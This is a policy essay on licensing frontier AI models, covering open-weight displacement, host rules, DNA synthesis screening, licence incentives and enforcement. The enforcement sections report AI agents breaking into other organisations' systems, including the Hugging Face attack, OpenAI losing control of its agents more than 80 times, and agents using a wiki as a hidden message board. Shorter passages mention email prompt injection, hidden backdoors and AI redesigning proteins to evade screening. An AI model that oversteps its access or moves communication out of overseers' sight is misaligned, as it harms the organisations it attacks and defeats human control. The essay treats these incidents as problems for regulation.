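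The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in July that he was considering a stronger measure, sanctions on Moonshot. Sanctions would stop an American cloud provider from paying Moonshot a share of its revenue, but it is less clear that they would stop the provider from running weights it had already downloaded for free.

Rules for hosts do not cover organisations with enough servers to run the models themselves, including most governments and probably some criminal groups. Users can also send requests to a host in another country or directly to Moonshot's service. Many open-weight models are small enough to run without a host.

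Governments could also target the website that distributes the weights. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro's weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Hugging Face is an American company, and a government could order it to take a model down. That would stop some casual users, but anyone who already had the files could put them on another site the same day.

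### The businesses and people that use it

In July American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would be fairly easy to enforce against large companies, which keep records and have lawyers, but it would do almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse. Anthropic made this argument against the ban, even though the ban would have helped its sales, noting that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

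A ban would also be expensive for companies that rely on cheap Chinese models. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set a terrible precedent. Developers in every other country could keep using the models, so American researchers would fall behind in studying them, and the risk of an attack from abroad would stay the same.

Rules for businesses make more sense when the danger is an accident or a hidden flaw. A bank that uses K3 to handle customer accounts should know whether a malicious email can take control of the model. Just Security proposes federal standards for measuring such weaknesses, including hidden backdoors, that would apply equally to open, closed, American and foreign models. It expects no Chinese model would pass. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that includes CAISI, can already issue such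 standards but cannot make them binding. The government could still refuse to buy products that fail them.

A rule can also apply to users who request hazardous functions. A service might let anyone use it to write ordinary code but require proof of identity and a legitimate job before it helps to attack a network. This wouldn't affect most customers, but it would put a heavier burden on students and volunteers who do useful security work and may have no employer to vouch for them.

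Whether K3's users face an identity check depends entirely on who runs the model. CAISI found that the version on Moonshot's servers did not refuse offensive tasks. An American host of the same model could add an identity check. Someone who runs a private copy faces no check, and no licensing rule will change that. A government can still prosecute that person for breaking into a computer, and software companies can fix the flaws the model would exploit.

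### The company that makes the DNA

A model can help to design a virus, but building one requires DNA. Laboratories usually buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Before filling an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the buyer got help from K3, a closed American model or a textbook.

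Rules on companies that sell synthetic DNA therefore reach all four groups outside an AI licence, including people with private copies of a model. They also leave almost all honest AI users unaffected, because those users don't order DNA. Leaders of rival AI companies have agreed on such rules when they agreed on little else. Robert Hart of The Verge reports that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed an open letter asking Congress for them.

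The signatories wanted a law because some sellers do not screen, though many do so voluntarily. The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* describes two bills. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which a House committee approved in April 2025, would produce voluntary standards. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, in the Senate, would require the Commerce Department to issue mandatory rules. The signatories also urged states to base their own requirements on existing federal guidelines, to avoid conflicting laws.

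DNA screening has the same weakness as a partial AI licence, because a buyer whom one company refuses can try another that doesn't check. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that have agreed to screen orders, has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but the share of dangerous orders that screening stops could be lower. If the United States made screening mandatory for American sellers, buyers could still order from foreign companies that don't screen, unless the rule also covered imported DNA.

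Screening can also fail at companies that do it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognised their DNA. Updated software then caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. Laboratories can also avoid suppliers' screening by buying a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA, unless the machine has screening built in.

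Cyberattacks have no equivalent of the DNA supplier, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. A government that relied on physical safeguards would therefore still need rules for hosts and developers to address the hacking ability Moonshot reported for K3.1 Pro.

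## Making a licence worth holding

Rules for clouds, hosts and DNA suppliers work whether or not a developer wants a licence. A government can also give developers a reason to want one. If a licence brings only burdens, companies that can stay abroad or just under the threshold will do so, and the licence will mostly cover companies that had no choice. American broadcasters accepted their duties because a licence gave them a frequency to broadcast on. An AI licence comes with no such reward, so lawmakers would have to add some, and most of the possible rewards would reduce safety somewhat.

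### Supervision in return for support

*Shadow banking and the four pillars of traditional financial intermediation* (Farhi and Tirole, 2021) explains why four things usually go together in ordinary banking: lending to small businesses, insured deposits, access to central bank loans in a crisis, and supervision. Shadow banks mostly do without all four.

In Farhi and Tirole's model, a bank may suddenly need cash to keep a project going, and a careless bank is more likely to need it. The government can promise a rescue, which costs taxpayers less if supervisors keep the bank careful. In the working-paper version (2018), they assume that supervision costs a bank more than the bank gains from investors' extra confidence, so no bank would volunteer if supervision were all it got.

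Suppose supervision costs a bank 5 but lets it raise 2 more from investors, and a guaranteed rescue is worth 4 to the bank. If it has both, it can raise another 2. The bank then loses 3 with supervision alone, gains 4 with the guarantee alone, and gains 3 with both. It would prefer the guarantee without supervision, so the government has to deny unsupervised banks the guarantee or charge them heavily for it.

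A bank can also leave supervision and become a shadow bank, so the government has to make supervised banking at least as attractive, for instance by charging less for deposit insurance. Farhi and Tirole criticise the American reforms after the 2008 crisis for separating supervision from emergency lending. The reforms gave the Federal Reserve more authority over the securities-trading arms of large banks, but made it harder for the Fed to lend to them in a crisis.

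Foreign and open-weight AI developers can avoid supervision by leaving the regulated sector, much as banks can in Farhi and Tirole's analysis. As in banking, the rewards for accepting supervision need to be withheld from companies that skip it. If a government buys from unlicensed developers on the same terms, its contracts give nobody a reason to apply for a licence. Farhi and Tirole also worry that a supervised bank will pass public support to an unsupervised partner, so an AI licensee's privileges should cover only its licensed models.

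A licence can offer AI developers less than it offers banks. Only a government can rescue a whole banking system, because only a government can tax, and AI developers need nothing from the government that is worth as much.

### Protection from lawsuits

A developer facing claims over a catastrophe might value a limit on its liability more than anything else a licence could offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the total liability of American nuclear plant operators, and requires them to carry insurance and pay into a shared fund after a serious accident.

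Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says that obeying a federal regime should not by itself bring immunity, a safe harbour (legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions) or a presumption against liability under state law. This is the safer position because licensing tests cover a few known dangers, while the threat of a lawsuit also gives a company reason to look for others. If lawmakers cap liability, the cap should cover only dangers that the regulator has tested for, require insurance, and end if the company hid something.

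Protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, compromises safety less and may even improve it. Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from testing models together or sharing safety information. An article in Lawfare gives a possible example: OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025 but concentrated on ones already public, perhaps because sharing unreleased models would have attracted regulators' attention. Companies might also want to agree to pause development after a dangerous test result. But such an agreement restricts output, as a cartel does, so companies should have to show the regulator the agreement and the safety reason for it to receive protection.

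### The safe harbour for open weights

The leading American AI companies want legal room to cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes an antitrust safe harbour for this, but a company that claimed it would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbour would not protect the company from claims over harm the models cause.

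The institute's main argument is that American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers who want to plan ahead choose Chinese models. A release schedule would give them a domestic alternative that any host could run, and competition between hosts would keep its price low.

This could reduce the harm from displacement. In the earlier example, unlicensed use was twice as harmful as licensed use had been, and the licence raised total harm once more than half of all use left the licensed models. A fifth of the use that left stopped, and the rest moved to unlicensed models. Suppose half of the use that moved went to tested American models that were only a quarter as harmful as the other unlicensed ones. The use that moved would then be 1.25 times as harmful, on average, as licensed use had been. Even if all use left the licensed models, total harm would be 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the same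 as before the licence.

A tested open-weight model would be much safer only if it lacked the dangerous abilities, because users can remove its refusals. A fixed release schedule would also pressure evaluators to pass a model by its release date. A failed evaluation should therefore cancel the release but leave the company's antitrust protection in place. The law would also have to define "capable", or companies could meet the schedule by releasing models that nobody wanted.

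### One national rule

American developers would like a single federal law to preempt, or replace, the states' AI laws. A June 2026 draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could have kept regulating how people use AI, but not how companies build it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* notes that critics consider the building stage the most important for safety.

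Senate negotiators discussed a stronger exchange in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws but also require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and its developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October, and it offered much less in return for preemption. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that evaluators could have certified themselves and that the Commerce Department would have needed a court order to block a model. The court would have had to consider the harm of blocking the model to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of letting it go ahead. The department could never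 have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. State legislatures and courts could not have suspended a model over catastrophic risk either. Hashim did credit the bill with good provisions on company security.

The leaked bill is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had asked for in June. The company urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), and its framework called for any preemption to be read narrowly. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar imbalance in an OpenAI proposal, which specified preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that would replace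 state law.

Preemption of state laws must be limited to licensees to give developers a reason to apply. If it covers everyone, a company below the threshold escapes the state laws without accepting any federal duties. Preemption should also apply only to dangers that the licence addresses, and lapse if the federal regulator is not working by a set date.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the November version of the FRONTIER Act as having a "federal floor". A floor normally lets states add stricter rules, which is safer but leaves developers with less uniform rules. Whether states can add such rules could soon matter in California, where a report commissioned by the governor recommends that the state be able to order emergency shutdowns and limit how far AI improves itself.

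### Public contracts and recognition abroad

Governments could reserve some of their AI contracts for licensees at little extra cost, since agencies need to check what they buy anyway. Cloud companies already face a similar requirement under FedRAMP, a federal programme begun in 2011 that assesses the security of cloud services for government use. The standards for hidden flaws that Just Security proposed could serve the same purpose for AI models. A host that wanted federal business would then have a reason to press developers such as Moonshot to submit their models for assessment.

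A government that depends on a model may hesitate to withdraw its licence. Agencies should have a second supplier ready, and the officials who buy models should not decide who gets a licence.

If other countries recognised a licence, developers could avoid repeating the same tests in each one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation through June 2026, finds that four measures for frontier developers appear repeatedly in American and foreign laws and bills. Companies could therefore already reuse some of their work in several countries. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries would go further by making market access depend on a shared standard.

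A regulator that recognises another's approvals can lose some of its own oversight. European aviation authorities relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the American agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, European regulators did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. AI regulators could accept each other's test results but keep the power to run more tests and to block a model.

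### A deadline for the regulator

A developer can plan around a 60-day review much more easily than one of unknown length. The June 2026 executive order limited early government access to 30 days. Amodei gives drugs as an example of how slow approval can become, with a typical candidate taking seven to eight years to get through regulation.

Most of that time goes on trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had deadlines for the final review since a 1992 law let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. It now aims to decide most standard applications within about ten months. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed their analysis, but deadlines could plausibly create the same danger for AI, since evaluators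 can almost always find another test worth running.

The consequence of the regulator missing its deadline matters more than the deadline's length. Automatic approval would reward a company for submitting a confusing application late, and nobody could reverse the release of an open-weight model. For a hazardous model, the regulator should have to approve, refuse, or publish its reasons for an extension. Automatic approval is reasonable for a model that has already passed a screening test for dangerous abilities.

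### Making the licence cheaper

Screening would also reduce costs. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and a full review costs $20 million. Fully reviewing all of them would cost $800 million. Screening each model for $1 million and fully reviewing only the five that failed would cost $140 million. The screening test would have to be reliable, because a dangerous model that passed it would not get a full review.

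Small companies also need somewhere to do the testing. A public laboratory could provide secure computers, virologists and a private set of test questions, so a company with 30 employees would not need its own. The American and British institutes that tested Kimi K3 already do some of this work.

Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. Private evaluators would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose them. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, commenting on the leaked bill, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The regulator could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on licensees' revenue. With a 0.3% levy, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $30 million, and one with $100 million would pay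 $300,000.

Small firms could also have simpler forms and no fee for a first application. They should not get an easier test of whether their models help people make biological weapons, because the damage from such a weapon does not depend on the size of the firm that developed the model.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan Amodei published in November "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics have made the same charge about scrutiny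 of open-weight models, because companies with closed models would gain from it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A $30 million licence would take 0.3% of the revenue of a $10 billion company and 30% of the revenue of a $100 million one. The advocates would exempt the smaller company. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* explains that Anthropic's June framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if they come from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A company that barely met the revenue test would spend 6% of its AI revenue on a $30 million licence. That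 is a real burden, but it would hardly keep out start-ups, and most of the custom models Sacks is worried about would be exempt.

The exemption answers Sacks, but it leaves a gap for displacement because a small downloadable model can be dangerous too. It also works less well once the licence carries rewards. An exempt start-up would pay nothing, but it could not bid for reserved contracts or join a protected safety agreement. Exempt companies should therefore be able to apply voluntarily, for a fee they can afford.

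Some rewards are more open to abuse than others. A contract reserved for licensees is worth more to each of them when few rivals have a licence, so large companies have a reason to make licences hard to get. A decision deadline gives them less reason to do this, because it is worth about the same however many companies hold a licence.

Smaller laboratories have a more immediate complaint about the August framework, which the government has not published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it. The government had shown it to selected companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that has seen the rules can prepare a model for review, while its competitors have to guess what the rules require. The government may need to keep some cyberattack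 tests secret, but it could publish who qualifies, how the review works and how to appeal.

Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism in decisions to block a model. Published rules and written reasons for each decision would be a good start, and they would help small applicants the most.

### When joining pays

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a foreign developer publishes its weights and also sells a service in the country that requires a licence. Without a licence, it makes $30 million a year there, partly through local hosts, and has a 10% chance of a $40 million fine. With a licence, it would make $40 million before costs, because some customers buy only from licensees.

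| Yearly result, in millions of dollars | No licence | Licence with costs only | Licence with rewards | Licence with rewards and shared testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from private customers | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Profit from public contracts | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Savings from one national rule and recognition abroad | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Testing and paperwork | 0 | −30 | −30 | −18 |
| Sales lost while waiting for approval | 0 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
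| Expected fines | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 0 | 18 | 30 |

A licence that brought only costs would eliminate the developer's profit. Rewards, including a deadline that halves the wait, restore $18 million of it, but the developer would still earn more without a licence. Holding one is more profitable only if shared testing also cuts the cost of compliance.

The government could instead raise the chance of a fine. If the licence brought only costs, that chance would have to exceed 75% before a developer gained by joining. With rewards, it would have to exceed 30%, and with shared testing as well, any chance of a fine would be enough. Rewards and low costs therefore matter more for a regulator that rarely catches foreign developers than for one that usually does.

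The same change in the law can affect developers very differently. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) finds that an AI model's initial performance determines when a higher penalty or a stricter definition of open source greatly changes how its developer releases it.

A large domestic developer would apply for a licence without any rewards. If it makes $2 billion a year in the country and the regulator can shut its service down, it will accept a licence that costs $40 million and brings no benefits. Rewarding such a company achieves little unless it keeps the company from moving or lobbying against the law. The government should put more effort into rewards that matter to foreign and smaller developers, such as recognition abroad and cheap testing, than into liability protection for companies that would have applied anyway.

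## Enforcing against the unlicensed and checking for displacement

The benefits of a licence matter little if companies can operate without one and face no penalty. Regulators tend to spend most of their effort on licensed companies, which are easier to investigate. A licensing law has to correct for this tendency, and the authority also needs figures to tell whether activity is moving outside the licence.

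### Why regulators pick the easy cases

A licensed developer files reports, owns assets and answers the regulator's letters. Its own incident report may supply most of the evidence in a case against it. An anonymous group that alters an open-weight model submits no reports, and an investigator may spend months identifying its members.

Suppose a case about a licensee's late report takes two weeks of an investigator's time and always ends in a penalty, while a case against an unlicensed developer takes 40 weeks and succeeds a quarter of the time. In 40 weeks, the investigator can win 20 reporting cases or, on average, a quarter of an unlicensed one. The unlicensed case is the better use of time only if winning it prevents more than 80 times as much harm as winning a reporting case. It may well, since a late report often harms nobody. But a regulator that has to show the legislature how many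 penalties it has imposed will choose the reporting cases, much as the FDA found Juul easier to pursue than Chinese makers of disposable e-cigarettes.

A small staff makes the problem worse. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Whom regulators reached in 2026

Neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws require a licence, but their first enforcement records are the closest available evidence. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

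Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It also sent safety questions to some of the most advanced developers, but skipped others because it was already in close contact with them. Missing summaries gave the AI Office an easy way to find companies that were not complying. A licensing authority could similarly find unlicensed models by comparing the models that hosts offer with its list of licences.

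In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known developers, about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Act may not cover the most serious incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

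All of these steps were requests for information, not fines or orders to withdraw a model. The Commission did not name the 30 companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any Chinese open-weight developer was among them.

In the United States, the public cases have centred on OpenAI. In February, a watchdog group alleged that the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model broke California's SB 53. The company told Fortune (2026) it was "confident in our compliance". Another complaint, made by the Midas Project in September, concerned risk assessments that OpenAI had promised but not published, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Neither allegation appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

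The Hugging Face attack brought a stronger response. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 16 November, and the title page of its complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to all businesses (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws by October, but no public case under either seems to have followed.

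*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. OpenAI has a point, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer (SHOOTonline, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). But the complaint describes an attack by hundreds of agents over two and a half days, and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public material. If that is true, OpenAI was easy to find but did not comply well. The American record therefore shows regulators pursuing a well-known company, but not punishing companies for obeying the law. It includes no known case against a developer that filed none of the reports a frontier law required.

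### Correcting the bias

A legislature could reserve part of the enforcement budget for unlicensed activity. A reasonable starting figure is the estimated share of hazardous use that takes place outside the licence. If that share is 40%, investigators would spend 40% of their time on unlicensed activity, and the authority could not move the money back to licensee cases when the unlicensed ones proved slow. If the authority cannot find the people running private copies, it could spend the money on inspecting hosts and testing prominent open-weight models.

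Some of the money should go on checking companies that claim not to need a licence. An open letter to EU leaders calls for the capacity to verify what developers declare about their compute and test results (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Under a compute threshold, a company just above it could avoid licensing entirely by understating its training compute by a few percent.

Tips from the public and from insiders can also help. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the AI Office has opened a complaints channel that anyone can use, and separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. But people will probably complain most about companies they know, so tips cannot replace investigators who look for lesser-known ones.

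Penalties should also be much higher for operating without a licence than for reporting errors. Current laws do not separate the two very well. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the EU's maximum fine is the same for breaking the main rules as for giving an incomplete answer.

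A penalty deters only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule divided by the chance of getting caught. If a company saves $30 million by skipping the licence, and the authority catches one in five companies that do this, the fine would have to exceed $150 million. A late report that saves $100,000, and that the authority almost always notices, needs a fine only slightly above $100,000. Because the fines for operating without a licence would be so large, a company that is unsure whether it needs one should be able to get a binding answer within a month. Fines work badly against foreign companies with no local assets, as the Dutch gambling regulator has found, so the main penalty for them should be the loss of local hosts and paying customers.

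Enforcement can also discourage companies from admitting problems. The California complaint cites OpenAI's admission to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A rival that had never counted its incidents would have given the state less evidence to cite. However, the case is a poor example of a company being punished for honesty, because OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim.

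In American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly waive or reduce penalties for a developer that reports an incident on time, describes it fully and fixes the cause. Deliberate violations would get no protection, and victims could still sue.

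The deadline for such protection has to be clear, because a company cannot rely on the protection if it doesn't know how long it has to report. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The EU requires a report "without undue delay". Cornelißen notes that the Commission confirmed receiving OpenAI's report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when it arrived.

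The authority should publish how many investigations, orders and penalties it has directed at licensees and at each group outside the licence, along with the staff hours spent and the fines collected. It would not need to name anyone. Without the hours, an authority could improve its figures by sending form letters to a hundred small developers.

### What to measure, and when to start

The authority should start measuring at least a year before the licence takes effect, and preferably before the legislature votes. Companies may change their plans as soon as they expect a law, so a baseline from the month before it starts could already include some displacement. Such early choices tend to last. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's first decisions about which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports will shape how it manages AI risk for years.

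The authority needs to calculate the channelisation rate, or licensed share, separately for total use and hazardous use. Hosts could supply counts of requests in a few categories, such as attacks on computer networks, without handing over the requests themselves. These counts would not cover private copies, so the authority would have to estimate their use from surveys and criminal investigations.

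A falling channelisation rate for hazardous use can be misleading, because total hazardous use may be falling too. Suppose that before the licence, licensed services carry out 60,000 hazardous requests a day and unlicensed models carry out 40,000. The licence then makes licensed services refuse most of them, so they carry out only 5,000, while the unlicensed number rises to 55,000. The channelisation rate falls from 60% to about 8%, but the total falls from 100,000 to 60,000. The authority should publish the numbers as well as the rate, and count refused requests separately.

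Incident counts by type of provider have a different bias, because licensees must report incidents and others need not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins in the summer of 2026, but that does not mean their models are more dangerous than those of developers that disclosed nothing. Reports from victims are a better basis for comparison. Hospitals, software companies and insurers could record which model an attacker used, when they can tell, and the authority could compare each type of provider's share of these attacks with its share of use.

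It should also record how developers release their models. If more capable models are kept for internal use, arrive late in the licensing country or appear as open weights, the licence may be changing developers' choices even if customers have not moved. Only a comparison with earlier years or other countries can separate the licence's effect from other changes in the industry.

To look for models clustered below the threshold, the authority could count training runs within 20% of it on either side. If eight of ten fall below, that is suspicious but not conclusive, because eight or more would do so about one time in 18 if each run were equally likely to fall on either side. Smaller runs are also more common than larger ones, so the authority should compare the pattern with the one before the law. It should also check the reported compute figures, because a dishonest developer would report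 a number just under the threshold.

### Twelve points or four?

Suppose unlicensed providers' share of AI use rises from 20% to 32% in the two years after a country's licence takes effect, and from 20% to 28% over the same period in a comparable country without a licence. The second country's eight-point rise estimates what would have happened in the first country without the licence, so about four points of the first country's 12-point rise may be due to the licence.

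This inference assumes that, without the licence, the unlicensed share would have risen by the same amount in both countries. Nobody can observe that, but the authority can check whether the two shares moved together in earlier years. If the first country's unlicensed share had already been growing one point a year faster, that difference would explain two of the four points.

The inference also fails if something else happens in only one country, such as the release of a good open-weight model in its language. The licence may affect the comparison country too, because developers waiting for approval might delay a model everywhere, which would push users in both countries toward unlicensed ones. If that caused three of the second country's eight points, the rise without any licence would have been five, and the licence's effect would be seven. An American licence would be especially hard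 to study this way, because so many countries use the same American services. The authority could instead compare customers in the United States whose preferred model was delayed with similar customers there whose model was not.

Measurement error matters a lot for an effect this small. If each of the four percentages could be wrong by two points in either direction, and the errors are independent, the margin of error on the final estimate is √(4 × 2²) = 4 points. The licence's effect could then be anywhere from zero to eight points.

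The unlicensed share can rise without anyone switching to an unlicensed provider. If some people stopped using AI, and licensed use fell from 80 million requests a day to 42.5 million while unlicensed use stayed at 20 million, the unlicensed share would rise from 20% to 32%. The authority should therefore make the same comparison with the number of requests, and repeat it for hazardous use.

### Deciding in advance when to change the licence

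Existing proposals mostly schedule reviews by date. The June federal draft would have required annual advice on its definitions from 2028, and its ban on certain state laws would have expired after three years. A licensing law could also specify which findings require a change. Otherwise, supporters could cite any sign of displacement as a reason to widen the licence, and opponents could cite the same sign as a reason to abolish it.

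The figures below are illustrative, and a legislature would need to adjust them to the quality of its data.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An unlicensed model shows an ability that would require a licence | Put duties on its hosts within 30 days, and require a licence from its developer if the law can reach it |
| Models cluster below the threshold for two years running | Lower the threshold, or require licences based on test results |
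| An ability has been available in downloadable models for a year, and reviews of closed models no longer reduce harm from it | End the wait before release for that ability |
| Displacement adds more harm than the licence prevents for a year, even after the authority has widened it | End the licence in six months unless the legislature renews it |

The authority should try widening the licence before ending it, because it can often still reach a named host or developer that users have moved to. If most of the displaced use is on private copies, a wider licence would achieve little, and the authority should instead loosen the conditions that drive ordinary users away.

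The trigger for ending the licence should use the low end of the estimated effect. In the example above, an estimate of zero to eight points would justify ending it only if the licence did more harm than good even at zero points. For catastrophic dangers, the triggers for widening the licence should depend on tests of what models can do, because the first incident could be the catastrophe.

A licensee that wanted the licence to end could deliberately set off a trigger by sending its customers to an unlicensed affiliate, which would lower the channelisation rate. The authority should therefore count use of the affiliate's services as the licensee's own. The authority also has an interest in the result, because ending the licence would eliminate much of its work. A national audit office, or another body that neither issues nor needs a licence, should make the final calculation.
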